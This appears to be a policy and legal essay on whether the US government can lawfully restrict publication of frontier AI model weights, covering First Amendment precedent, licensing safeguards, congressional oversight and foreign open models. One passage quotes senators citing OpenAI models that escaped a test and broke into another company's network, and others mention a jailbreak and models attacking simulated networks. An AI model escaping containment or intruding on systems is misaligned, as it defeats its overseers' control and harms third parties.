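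A February 2026 ruling helps the government more. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code (Krause, 2026). Anyone who claims protection must show that the code, as actually used, expresses something. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, who sends it to whom, what it is for and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not explain this.

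The ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so a judge in California, where many leading American AI developers are based, need not follow it. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). By 2 December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

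#### The arguments about weights themselves

One argument for protecting weights as speech is that they are the product of many expressive choices by the developer. Bartholdi relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about editorial control, to argue that a company makes similar choices when it selects training data, sets a model's aims and designs its guardrails. An article in Lawfare calls language models "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though its author admits that the point is contestable. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to NTIA, also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models.

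Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. People can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret a file of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. Raw scientific data can be just as unreadable, yet the First Amendment may protect it. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use data to describe the world, but mostly use weights to run a model.

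Weights also don't count as speech just because people can learn something from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock, but that does not make padlocks speech. Krause makes a similar point about aeronautical charts, which contain a lot of information but which courts have not given First Amendment protection because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

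The functional argument is more convincing for a commercial frontier model. Most people download a model such as Ergo to get work done, not to learn Amazon's opinions, which they couldn't find by reading the weights anyway. The argument is much weaker for a small model that a researcher posts so that colleagues can check a paper's results. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the researcher's release could count as speech while the commercial release might not, even if the files had the same format. Many releases serve both purposes, and no court has yet decided how to treat them.

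Rozenshtein allows two exceptions in which free-speech protection could apply to publishing weights. A developer might publish them to protest AI regulation, so that publishing them carries a message. A ban on sharing weights might also stop people from using a model to speak or to receive information. The second exception matters less while most users rely on hosted models and don't need the weights.

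### What the government would have to show

The government's burden depends on how a court classifies the order.

| How a court sees the order | What the government must show | Likely result for a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are a tool and not speech | A rational connection between the order and a legitimate aim | The order stands |
| Weights are speech, but the order targets what they do (intermediate scrutiny) | A substantial connection to an important interest, with other ways to communicate left open | The order probably stands if the developer can still offer the model online |
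| The order depends on what a model says (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction | Uncertain, and dependent on the test evidence |
| The order is a direct ban on a particular publication (classic prior restraint) | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage from publication | Hard to justify |

Courts have most often applied intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on code. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit used it to uphold a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the same reasoning to model weights, arguing that a law restricting them because they enable dangerous acts is not aimed at any idea they express. In the *Washington University Law Review*, Peter Salib reaches a compatible result on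 different grounds. He argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, since no protected speaker utters them, but that rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, still get a less demanding review.

Some safety tests examine what a model writes. Mark and Scher think a court could well treat a test for weapon-making instructions as a restriction on content, which would bring strict scrutiny. A test of whether a model can break into a network looks more like a test of conduct. The government might therefore have to meet a harder legal standard for biological dangers than for hacking, although it would also have a stronger interest to put forward, because pandemics could kill far more people.

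Narrow tailoring means the order must not restrict much more or much less than its purpose requires. An order that bans publication of the weights but lets the developer sell monitored access online is more likely to meet this test than one that stops all use of the model. Mark and Scher suggest basing the legal tests on the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, so that the government can show it has targeted specific dangers. Exempting equally dangerous models would weaken the government's case.

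Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that speculative harm can be a compelling concern. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would similarly give such groups a resource. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the law in *Holder* covered help that people coordinated with known groups, and a developer that posts weights for everybody does not coordinate with any group. The Court also said that it was not approving limits on independent speech that happened to benefit terrorists.

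### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as a court order against a newspaper, from an administrative one, such as a licensing system. They put limits on open release in the second group, which courts judge less harshly. That seems right for a rule that applies to every frontier developer. But an emergency order against one named model, a few days before its release, would look much more like the order against a newspaper.

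In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government, and the decision is still binding. The majority agreed only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication. The requirement that the government show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" comes from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined, though later courts and lawyers have treated it as the leading test.

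A government lawyer defending an order against a dangerous model would probably cite the only well-known case in which a federal court stopped publication of weapon designs. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The federal court in Wisconsin issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Later that month, Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

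This reasoning fits open weights well, because a mistaken release is the only error that can't be reversed. Warren also did not require the eventual harm to be imminent; even with a good description, a country would need years to build a hydrogen bomb.

The precedent is weak, however. A district court's ruling binds no other court, and no higher court reviewed this one. Warren could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly restricted nuclear weapons data, but no such statute covers model weights. Mark and Scher add that the government had direct proof of what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI had not been shown to cause comparable destruction. By December 2026, tests had shown an open model completing attacks on simulated networks, which is good evidence of ability but not evidence that publication would cause a catastrophe.

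The government gave up the case after others published the secret, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. A single leak could end an order against releasing model weights in the same way. An order could also fail from the start if a comparable open model were already public, because the government would struggle to show that this particular release would cause the damage. Marginal risk would therefore matter in court even if the statute behind the order required officials to ignore other models.

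### The Freedman safeguards

The Constitution does not forbid every system of advance approval. Maryland once required cinemas to submit each film to state censors. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, challenged the law by refusing to submit an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, it took two years to get the case to the Supreme Court. In *Freedman v. Maryland 380 U.S. 51 (1965)*, the justices unanimously reversed Freedman's conviction. The Supreme Court said that a state could require advance submission only with these safeguards:

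1. The censor has to prove that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
2. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Mark and Scher add that, under other licensing cases, the law must set clear standards for approval and refusal. In its withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit faulted the encryption rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and their procedure lacked the Freedman safeguards.

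A licensing law for weights could follow the same pattern. Suppose a developer submits a finished model on 1 March. The agency has 30 days to test it, so by 31 March it must either allow publication or ask a judge to forbid it. The judge then has 21 days to rule, until 21 April. The developer would wait at most 51 days for a first ruling, and the government would have to start the lawsuit. These figures are illustrative, but courts can work this fast. The Pentagon Papers case took 15 days from the first restraining order to the Supreme Court's decision.

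The burden of proof needs more adaptation. Maryland's censors could try to prove that a film was obscene, an established category of unprotected expression. No such category exists for dangerous models, so Congress would have to define the danger. It might, for example, allow a refusal only if the retrained model gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, beyond what other available tools give. The agency would then bring its test results to court.

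A secret threshold like the NSA's would be hard to defend in such a system, because a developer can't contest a standard it has never seen. Congress could publish the standard and keep only the test tasks secret, and the judge could examine those in private.

A missed deadline is a bigger problem for model weights than for films. If the law automatically granted a licence when the agency ran out of time, a shortage of testers could put a dangerous model on the internet permanently. If the law automatically refused one, officials could block any model by working slowly, which is the abuse the Freedman rules are meant to prevent. A better rule would make the agency ask a judge for more time and explain why it needs it. The weights would stay private for those few days, so the judge could still allow or block the release.

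Mark and Scher note that the government need not provide the Freedman safeguards if a court considers the scheme a content-neutral rule on the time, place and manner of speech. The Supreme Court accepted this for Chicago park permits in 2002, though it still required adequate standards and effective court review. Congress would be unwise to count on the exception, because a refusal to license weights can last indefinitely, whereas a group denied a park permit for one day can usually use the park on another.

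### Building in protection before the courts decide

Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A year earlier, Mark and Scher similarly advised policymakers to assume strong protection for AI models, so that lawsuits do not undo a system already in operation. This is sensible because a court could block a law without safeguards just when officials need it to stop a release.

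Mark and Scher expect courts to leave model weights unprotected, while Vagle treats the question as open. The Third Circuit's ruling, issued eight months before Vagle wrote, favours Mark and Scher's prediction, but the request for Supreme Court review supports Vagle's caution. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which covers the same legal questions, also presents its analysis as a starting point.

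Vagle's proposal covers licences for weights, while Mark and Scher would also consider licences for training and online access. They separately examine a plan to classify dangerous AI research. They expect that plan to face the severe test from the Pentagon Papers case, because research papers are much closer to ordinary speech than weights are. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license models, and they worry that normal agency procedure is too slow for AI.

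The emergency tools that officials have used or proposed are faster than a licensing system but more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. An export letter like the one Anthropic received takes effect without a judge's approval, and the company must sue to challenge it. A developer that received such a letter just before an open release would have a stronger First Amendment argument than Anthropic had. The review and appeal clauses of the pending bills would have to withstand the same argument.

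## Accountability to Congress, the courts and voters

A company that thinks an order against its model is unlawful can go to court. It is much harder to sue officials who learn that a model is dangerous and do nothing, because American judges have rarely reviewed an agency's decision not to act since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Companies' lawyers can therefore challenge excessive caution, but there may be nobody to challenge the neglect of a danger until somebody is hurt. Elected politicians can hold officials to account for both mistakes, but only if they know what the officials decided and why.

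Four devices make this possible:

1. **Authorisation by statute.** Congress decides in advance which official may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long.
2. **Disclosure.** Officials publish their rules and decisions, or at least report them to Congress.
3. **Court review.** A judge decides whether an order is lawful and can suspend or cancel it.
4. **Reversal by legislators.** Congress ends an order itself, or writes the law so that orders lapse unless somebody renews them.

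None of these checks works well alone. A statute can authorise a foolish decision, and a report achieves little if its readers have no power to respond. Judges can check whether officials followed the law, but they tend to defer to officials on whether something threatens national security. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models rested on a disputed reading of an older statute and ended after 18 days because the Commerce Department chose to lift them.

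### Elected officials or companies

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, a committee inside the company decided that the danger was acceptable, and the public had no say. A developer gains from a release while the public bears most of the risk, so even an honest company may accept more danger than the public would. Government officials answer to an elected president. They can also use secret intelligence, such as evidence that a hostile group is looking for a particular capability.

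Critics of the current system accept much of this argument. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have for decades reviewed other technologies with military uses. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff et al., 2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive", citing OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in July and broken into another company's network.

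A presidential election is a weak check on any single decision. Voters choose between candidates on the economy, immigration and much else, and very few will change their vote over one AI model. President Trump cannot be elected again. Voters also cannot judge a decision that officials keep secret.

A real case supports the fear of retaliation. The Defense Department and Anthropic disputed the terms of a contract in February 2026, and the department later declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge paused the government's ban on Anthropic's products. In a ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, the judge said the department could simply have stopped using Claude, and that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained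 dozens of factual errors. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), a district judge found on 28 August that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless".

Those rulings show that a court can recognise retaliation and stop some of it, though they did not concern the June export controls, which a different department imposed after a report of an actual jailbreak. But the final ruling came about six months after the dispute began, and other companies had been watching. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. If a company gives in because of what happened to a rival, it has no order to challenge in court.

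Political control can also weaken technical advice. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had begun informally supervising staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Closer contact might help the president understand test results, but it might also encourage testers to soften results that the White House would dislike. An informal arrangement leaves Congress few records to show whether this has happened.

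### The unpublished framework

In August 2026, officials finished a framework for reviewing models before release. It is a good test of accountability because it affects what the public may use, and the public has never seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* reports that Microsoft and Meta are also allowed to know the details.

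Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies will not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The officials who announced that the framework would be kept secret also told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

#### The administration's answer

Executive Order 14409 classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require officials to publish the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that some things are unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

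The better arguments for secrecy apply only to particular passages of the framework. It is supposed to contain rules for protecting unreleased models from theft, and those could help a thief. A foreign intelligence service could use the names of companies with early access to choose its targets. But a developer doesn't need those passages to know whether the government will review its model.

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public Citizen, accept that officials may need to withhold some portions of the framework but ask for its standards, requirements and structure to be released. De Mooy points to a precedent in export law, where officials have long published limits such as the length of an encryption key while keeping their own methods of assessment classified.

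#### What senators and a lawsuit obtained

The five senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day before the administration showed the framework to companies. Their nine questions covered most of what a developer or a voter would want to know:

- the standards for finding that a model threatens national security, and the criteria for imposing or lifting a restriction;
- the legal authority for restrictions, including for changes that officials request informally while a penalty is in prospect;
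- the officials who decide, and whether outside experts can help to design the benchmark;
- the notice, evidence and appeal available to a company;
- the effect on American customers and allies, and whether the restrictions push users towards Chinese models.

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also wrote that officials who use powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, must keep Congress "fully apprised". In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how far industry had influenced the framework. By early December, no public reply to the nine questions or hearing devoted to the framework had come to light. The administration may have replied in private, but voters would not be able to see that reply.

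On 7 August, the campaign group Protect Democracy asked for the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents.

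The refusal came on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. It had to describe them in an index, which offers the most detailed official account so far:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
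- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the only record the government produced on its legal authority for the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early. The government says the names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence.

The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified the framework later or the remark was only general. A judge could examine the document and decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons.

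The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Officials therefore seem to have kept approving early users long after that launch, probably for other models.

FOIA is a slow way to supervise decisions about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and an average of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. At that pace, an answer about a closed model could arrive after open models had caught up with that model.

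#### The abuses that secrecy would permit

Conner describes how a president could abuse secret rules. Before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, giving one party's campaign a stronger model. It could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It could also require changes to what a model says about politics before allowing its release. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", which makes such a demand easier to imagine.

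Conner presents these as possibilities, and no public evidence shows that any of them has happened. The election example would require a company's help, or at least its silence, because developers supply the customer lists and choose the partners with the government. A company waiting for permission to launch might well stay silent. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access and that officials have published no criteria for choosing them. Publishing the criteria, and the list itself once a model is on sale, would make such favouritism much harder with little loss of security.

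The exemption for open weights raises the question of whether Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, won it by lobbying. If officials published their reasons for the exemption, Congress could compare them with the test results. The coalition letter makes the opposite complaint, that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts small and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Both complaints could be right, since an exemption can help open developers while the secrecy prevents them from relying on it.

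De Mooy would judge any framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can find out what brings a model under the framework, how long a review lasts, who gets access, how to appeal and what the public will learn. Each review would end in a written decision, and officials would publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and what they decided. If they repeatedly failed to report, the programme would expire or return to Congress for a new vote.

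De Mooy would also let a developer release its model when the review period ended, unless the government used a legal power to stop it. For open weights, this rule has the same flaw as a licence granted automatically after a missed deadline.

### What the bills and export law require

The two House bills on emergency orders would provide more accountability than the August framework does. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a hearing, a way to go to court and regular reports. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu later introduced, has fewer protections. Export-control law has the fewest, and it is the only one of the three that officials can use now.

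| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Export-control law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | Each order, and a report every six months | A report on each order, with no fixed deadline | A yearly report on the whole system |
| Challenge within the department | Quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order | Petition within 48 hours and a decision within five days; silence means refusal | Appeal against some decisions, to the Commerce Department itself |
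| Route to court | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | No ordinary review of agency action; constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers remain |
| Automatic end | After 45 days, then 90 days for each final order or renewal | None | None |
| Effect on other powers | Only route for restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk | Other powers remain | Other powers remain |

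The FRONTIER Act's most valuable protection may be that it puts the burden of proof on the government. At the hearing, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that the order was justified. The developer would not have to prove that its model was safe, which nobody can do, because testing can show only that testers failed to find a dangerous ability. The order would also have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, so Congress would receive the reasons together with the decision.

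Under the Kill Switch draft, a company that received an order at noon on 1 March would have until noon on 3 March to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could challenge the order in the appeals court until 30 April, but the draft sets no deadline for the court to rule. A judge would have little to examine if the department had given no reasons. The draft would be better if it required the department to explain itself in court whenever the Secretary did not answer within the five days.

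The order would stay in force while the petition is pending. This is the right rule for open weights, because suspending the order for even one day would let the developer publish them. A wrongly accused company would lose some sales while it waits, so a quick decision is important.

Under the draft, confidential information that companies submit would be exempt from FOIA. That could protect real trade secrets, but voters would then depend on Congress to tell them what happened. A report to Congress reaches the public only if officials leave it unclassified or a committee manages to publish it. Neither bill's reporting clause would have made the August framework public, because the clauses cover only orders and the framework contains none.

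The export statute excludes most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets people challenge arbitrary action by federal agencies. Anthropic could have argued in June that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have had much more trouble arguing only that the evidence was poor.

The FRONTIER Act makes itself the exclusive route only when officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary could avoid the Act's hearing, time limit and report by giving a different reason for the next order. The June letter to Anthropic relied on rules about military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future letter might do the same. Congress could close this gap by adopting Conner's proposal, which asks for disclosure, access to courts and a possible congressional override whatever authority officials use, and for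 open-weight models as well as closed ones.

Informal requests are harder to control. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and neither bill's appeal process would have applied to that request. Congress could require officials to record any request to delay or change a model and report it within a few days. It would not have to make every request public immediately.

The FRONTIER Act would take some power from state governments. Their attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the reporting duties, but states could not impose new rules on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. If a federal administration neglected a danger, voters could no longer turn to their state legislature for a law on these subjects.

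### Why Congress cannot simply cancel an order

Congress cannot authorize a single chamber to reverse a bad order by vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired, and immigration officials allowed him to remain. A statute let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held that a vote that changes somebody's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and present it to the president, who can veto it. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling doomed similar clauses in nearly 200 statutes.

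A clause that let the House cancel an order against an open-weight model would fail for the same reason. So would a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president never signs. Congress can use a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. But the president whose administration issued the order can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the order in force.

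The National Emergencies Act shows how this works in practice. Congress passed it in 1976 to control presidents' use of emergency powers, and originally allowed itself to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. In 1985, after *Chadha*, it changed the law to require a joint resolution. In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the number needed. Congress passed another resolution that autumn, and Trump vetoed that too. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, when President Biden signed the resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

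Expiry dates have not worked much better. An emergency under the Act ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a notice. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. The Act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades.

The Act helps a minority force a vote, because committees and party leaders have only a few weeks to bring a resolution to the floor. But a majority can suspend this deadline. In March 2025, the House avoided votes on Trump's emergency tariffs by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days under the Act.

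Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could challenge each renewal in court. That makes routine renewal less likely than under the National Emergencies Act, though a Secretary could still repeat a weak finding for years if judges deferred to it.

Congress could require a long restriction to end unless both chambers approved it. The president could then no longer preserve an order with a veto. This rule would not conflict with *Chadha*, because the president would already have signed the law containing the expiry date. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed such a rule for national emergencies in 2019, with a 30-day limit. But if the Senate's usual rules applied, 41 senators could end an order by blocking the vote on approving it, so the law would have to guarantee a decision by simple majority.

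This rule is attractive for hosted models but risky for open-weight models, because an order could lapse during a summer recess and the developer could publish the weights before Congress returned.

A combination would work better. The Secretary's orders could last for the first 135 days under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, with a guaranteed vote in both chambers on any resolution to end them. After that, a restriction would need approval by Congress. If Congress had not voted in time, a judge could extend the restriction for a few weeks to allow a vote. Many orders about hacking would never reach this stage, because open models elsewhere would probably have caught up. Orders about biological weapons might reach it, and Congress should vote on a ban that lasts for years.

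### A department or an independent agency

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to issue orders to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The advantages are that one person can act overnight and everyone knows the president is responsible for the result. The Senate has to confirm the Secretary, and Congress can call the Secretary to testify. But the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license outside assessors. The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no Senate vote on that appointment.

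An independent agency would be less influenced by the president's political interests. Congress has usually given such agencies several commissioners from both parties, who serve fixed terms. The president can remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Commissioners with secure jobs have less reason to punish a company that has quarrelled with the White House, and staggered terms preserve expertise when a new president takes office. But voters have no quick way to correct the commissioners. An independent commission can also grow too close to the industry it regulates, and five commissioners might vote too late to stop a release planned for the next morning.

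The legal basis for this independence has become much weaker. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal. Trump dismissed one of its Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court let the dismissal take effect that September while it considered whether such protection was constitutional. Congress should therefore not design an AI agency that works only if its members are protected from dismissal.

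Other protections don't depend on limiting the president's power to remove officials. Congress could give the testing to one body and the decision to another, so that an official who wanted to ignore a result would have to do so in writing. It could require testers to send their findings to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, which would reduce the effect of informal pressure from the White House. A single official could issue the first short order, and a bipartisan commission could vote on any longer one. The president could still dismiss the commission's members, but would have to do so openly.

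Congress also has its own investigator, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether the licensed outside assessors were independent of the AI industry. The GAO could also review emergency orders by reading the classified file and telling legislators whether the evidence supported the decision. It could not issue or cancel an order, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

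### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then chair the committees, which decide on hearings and can issue subpoenas. The senators who wrote in August could only ask, because they were in the minority. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects inquiries to begin early in the new Congress and advises AI companies to review their dealings with the government before then. It also advises them to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This could matter to Anthropic because of the promises it made when it got its models back.

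FOIA's exemptions do not allow officials to withhold records from Congress, so a committee has a better claim to the seven-page framework than Protect Democracy does. The administration could still claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. Such disputes can take years. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. A committee might learn more quickly by questioning the AI companies that have read the framework, though they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

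The new majority also has leverage because the administration needs its votes. The Senate can delay nominees until officials answer the August questions, and both chambers can add reporting requirements to the annual bills that fund the government and the armed forces. If Trump vetoed those bills, he would also be rejecting the money in them. He could more easily veto a separate bill on AI orders, so its sponsors would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

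Congress can hold a hearing without the president's signature, and a hearing could quickly settle whether the framework still exempts open-weight models. Legislators could also ask which official would decide to delay an American open model if government testers found it dangerous a week before release, and under what law.

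## Whether national rules can bind foreign developers and determined users

An American order can stop an American company from publishing a model, but it can't stop Moonshot AI in Beijing from publishing an equally dangerous one a few months later. It also can't easily stop a determined person from getting banned weights from a foreign website or from somebody who already has a copy. These are separate problems, though critics of national rules often treat them as a single objection. How much foreign developers weaken an order depends mainly on how long they take to publish a comparable model, while the importance of determined users depends mainly on how much of the harm comes from people willing to seek out banned weights.

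### Foreign releases in the summer of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, one day after the Commerce Department's directive against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai advertised the model by promising access without borders. The day after Z.ai's release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence, but training a large model takes much longer than a day or two, so the directive could have influenced little more than the release dates and the advertising. The Commerce Department had no power under American law to stop either release.

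GLM-5.2 could replace Fable 5 in much ordinary work, but CAISI's tests showed that it would be a poorer substitute for attackers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, came closer to the frontier. It rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Kimi K3 was still well behind at hacking, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 only after about five months. So foreign developers do publish models that an American rule might forbid, but in 2026 they did so with a delay.

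Many users would switch to Chinese open models if the United States restricted its own. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that other developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It argues that restricting American open models would probably not slow China and would send more of the world to Chinese ones. That seems right for universities, start-ups and governments that want a model they can adapt. Singapore already builds its national model on Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

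### The proposal to ban Chinese models

In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials discussed restrictions on Chinese open models. Press reports said that some officials were considering banning American companies from using these models, and Axios reported that the administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones. But the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

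The industry answered with a letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed later. The letter argues that closing a model does not make it safe, because thieves can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It adds that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure, and that outside researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

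The argument about single points of failure is good, as Fable 5's customers had learned in June. The claim about safeguards is weaker, because researchers' safeguards for an open model protect only the people who choose to install them. Many signatories also had money at stake because they build products on open models or, like Nvidia, sell the chips that run them.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban that applied to American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that it would mainly protect companies like Anthropic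 from competition.

A ban also wouldn't help with Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. China could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, without publishing any weights.

A ban would also have drawbacks at home. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The administration's August framework instead left open models out of its reviews.

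### Whether an imperfect ban still helps

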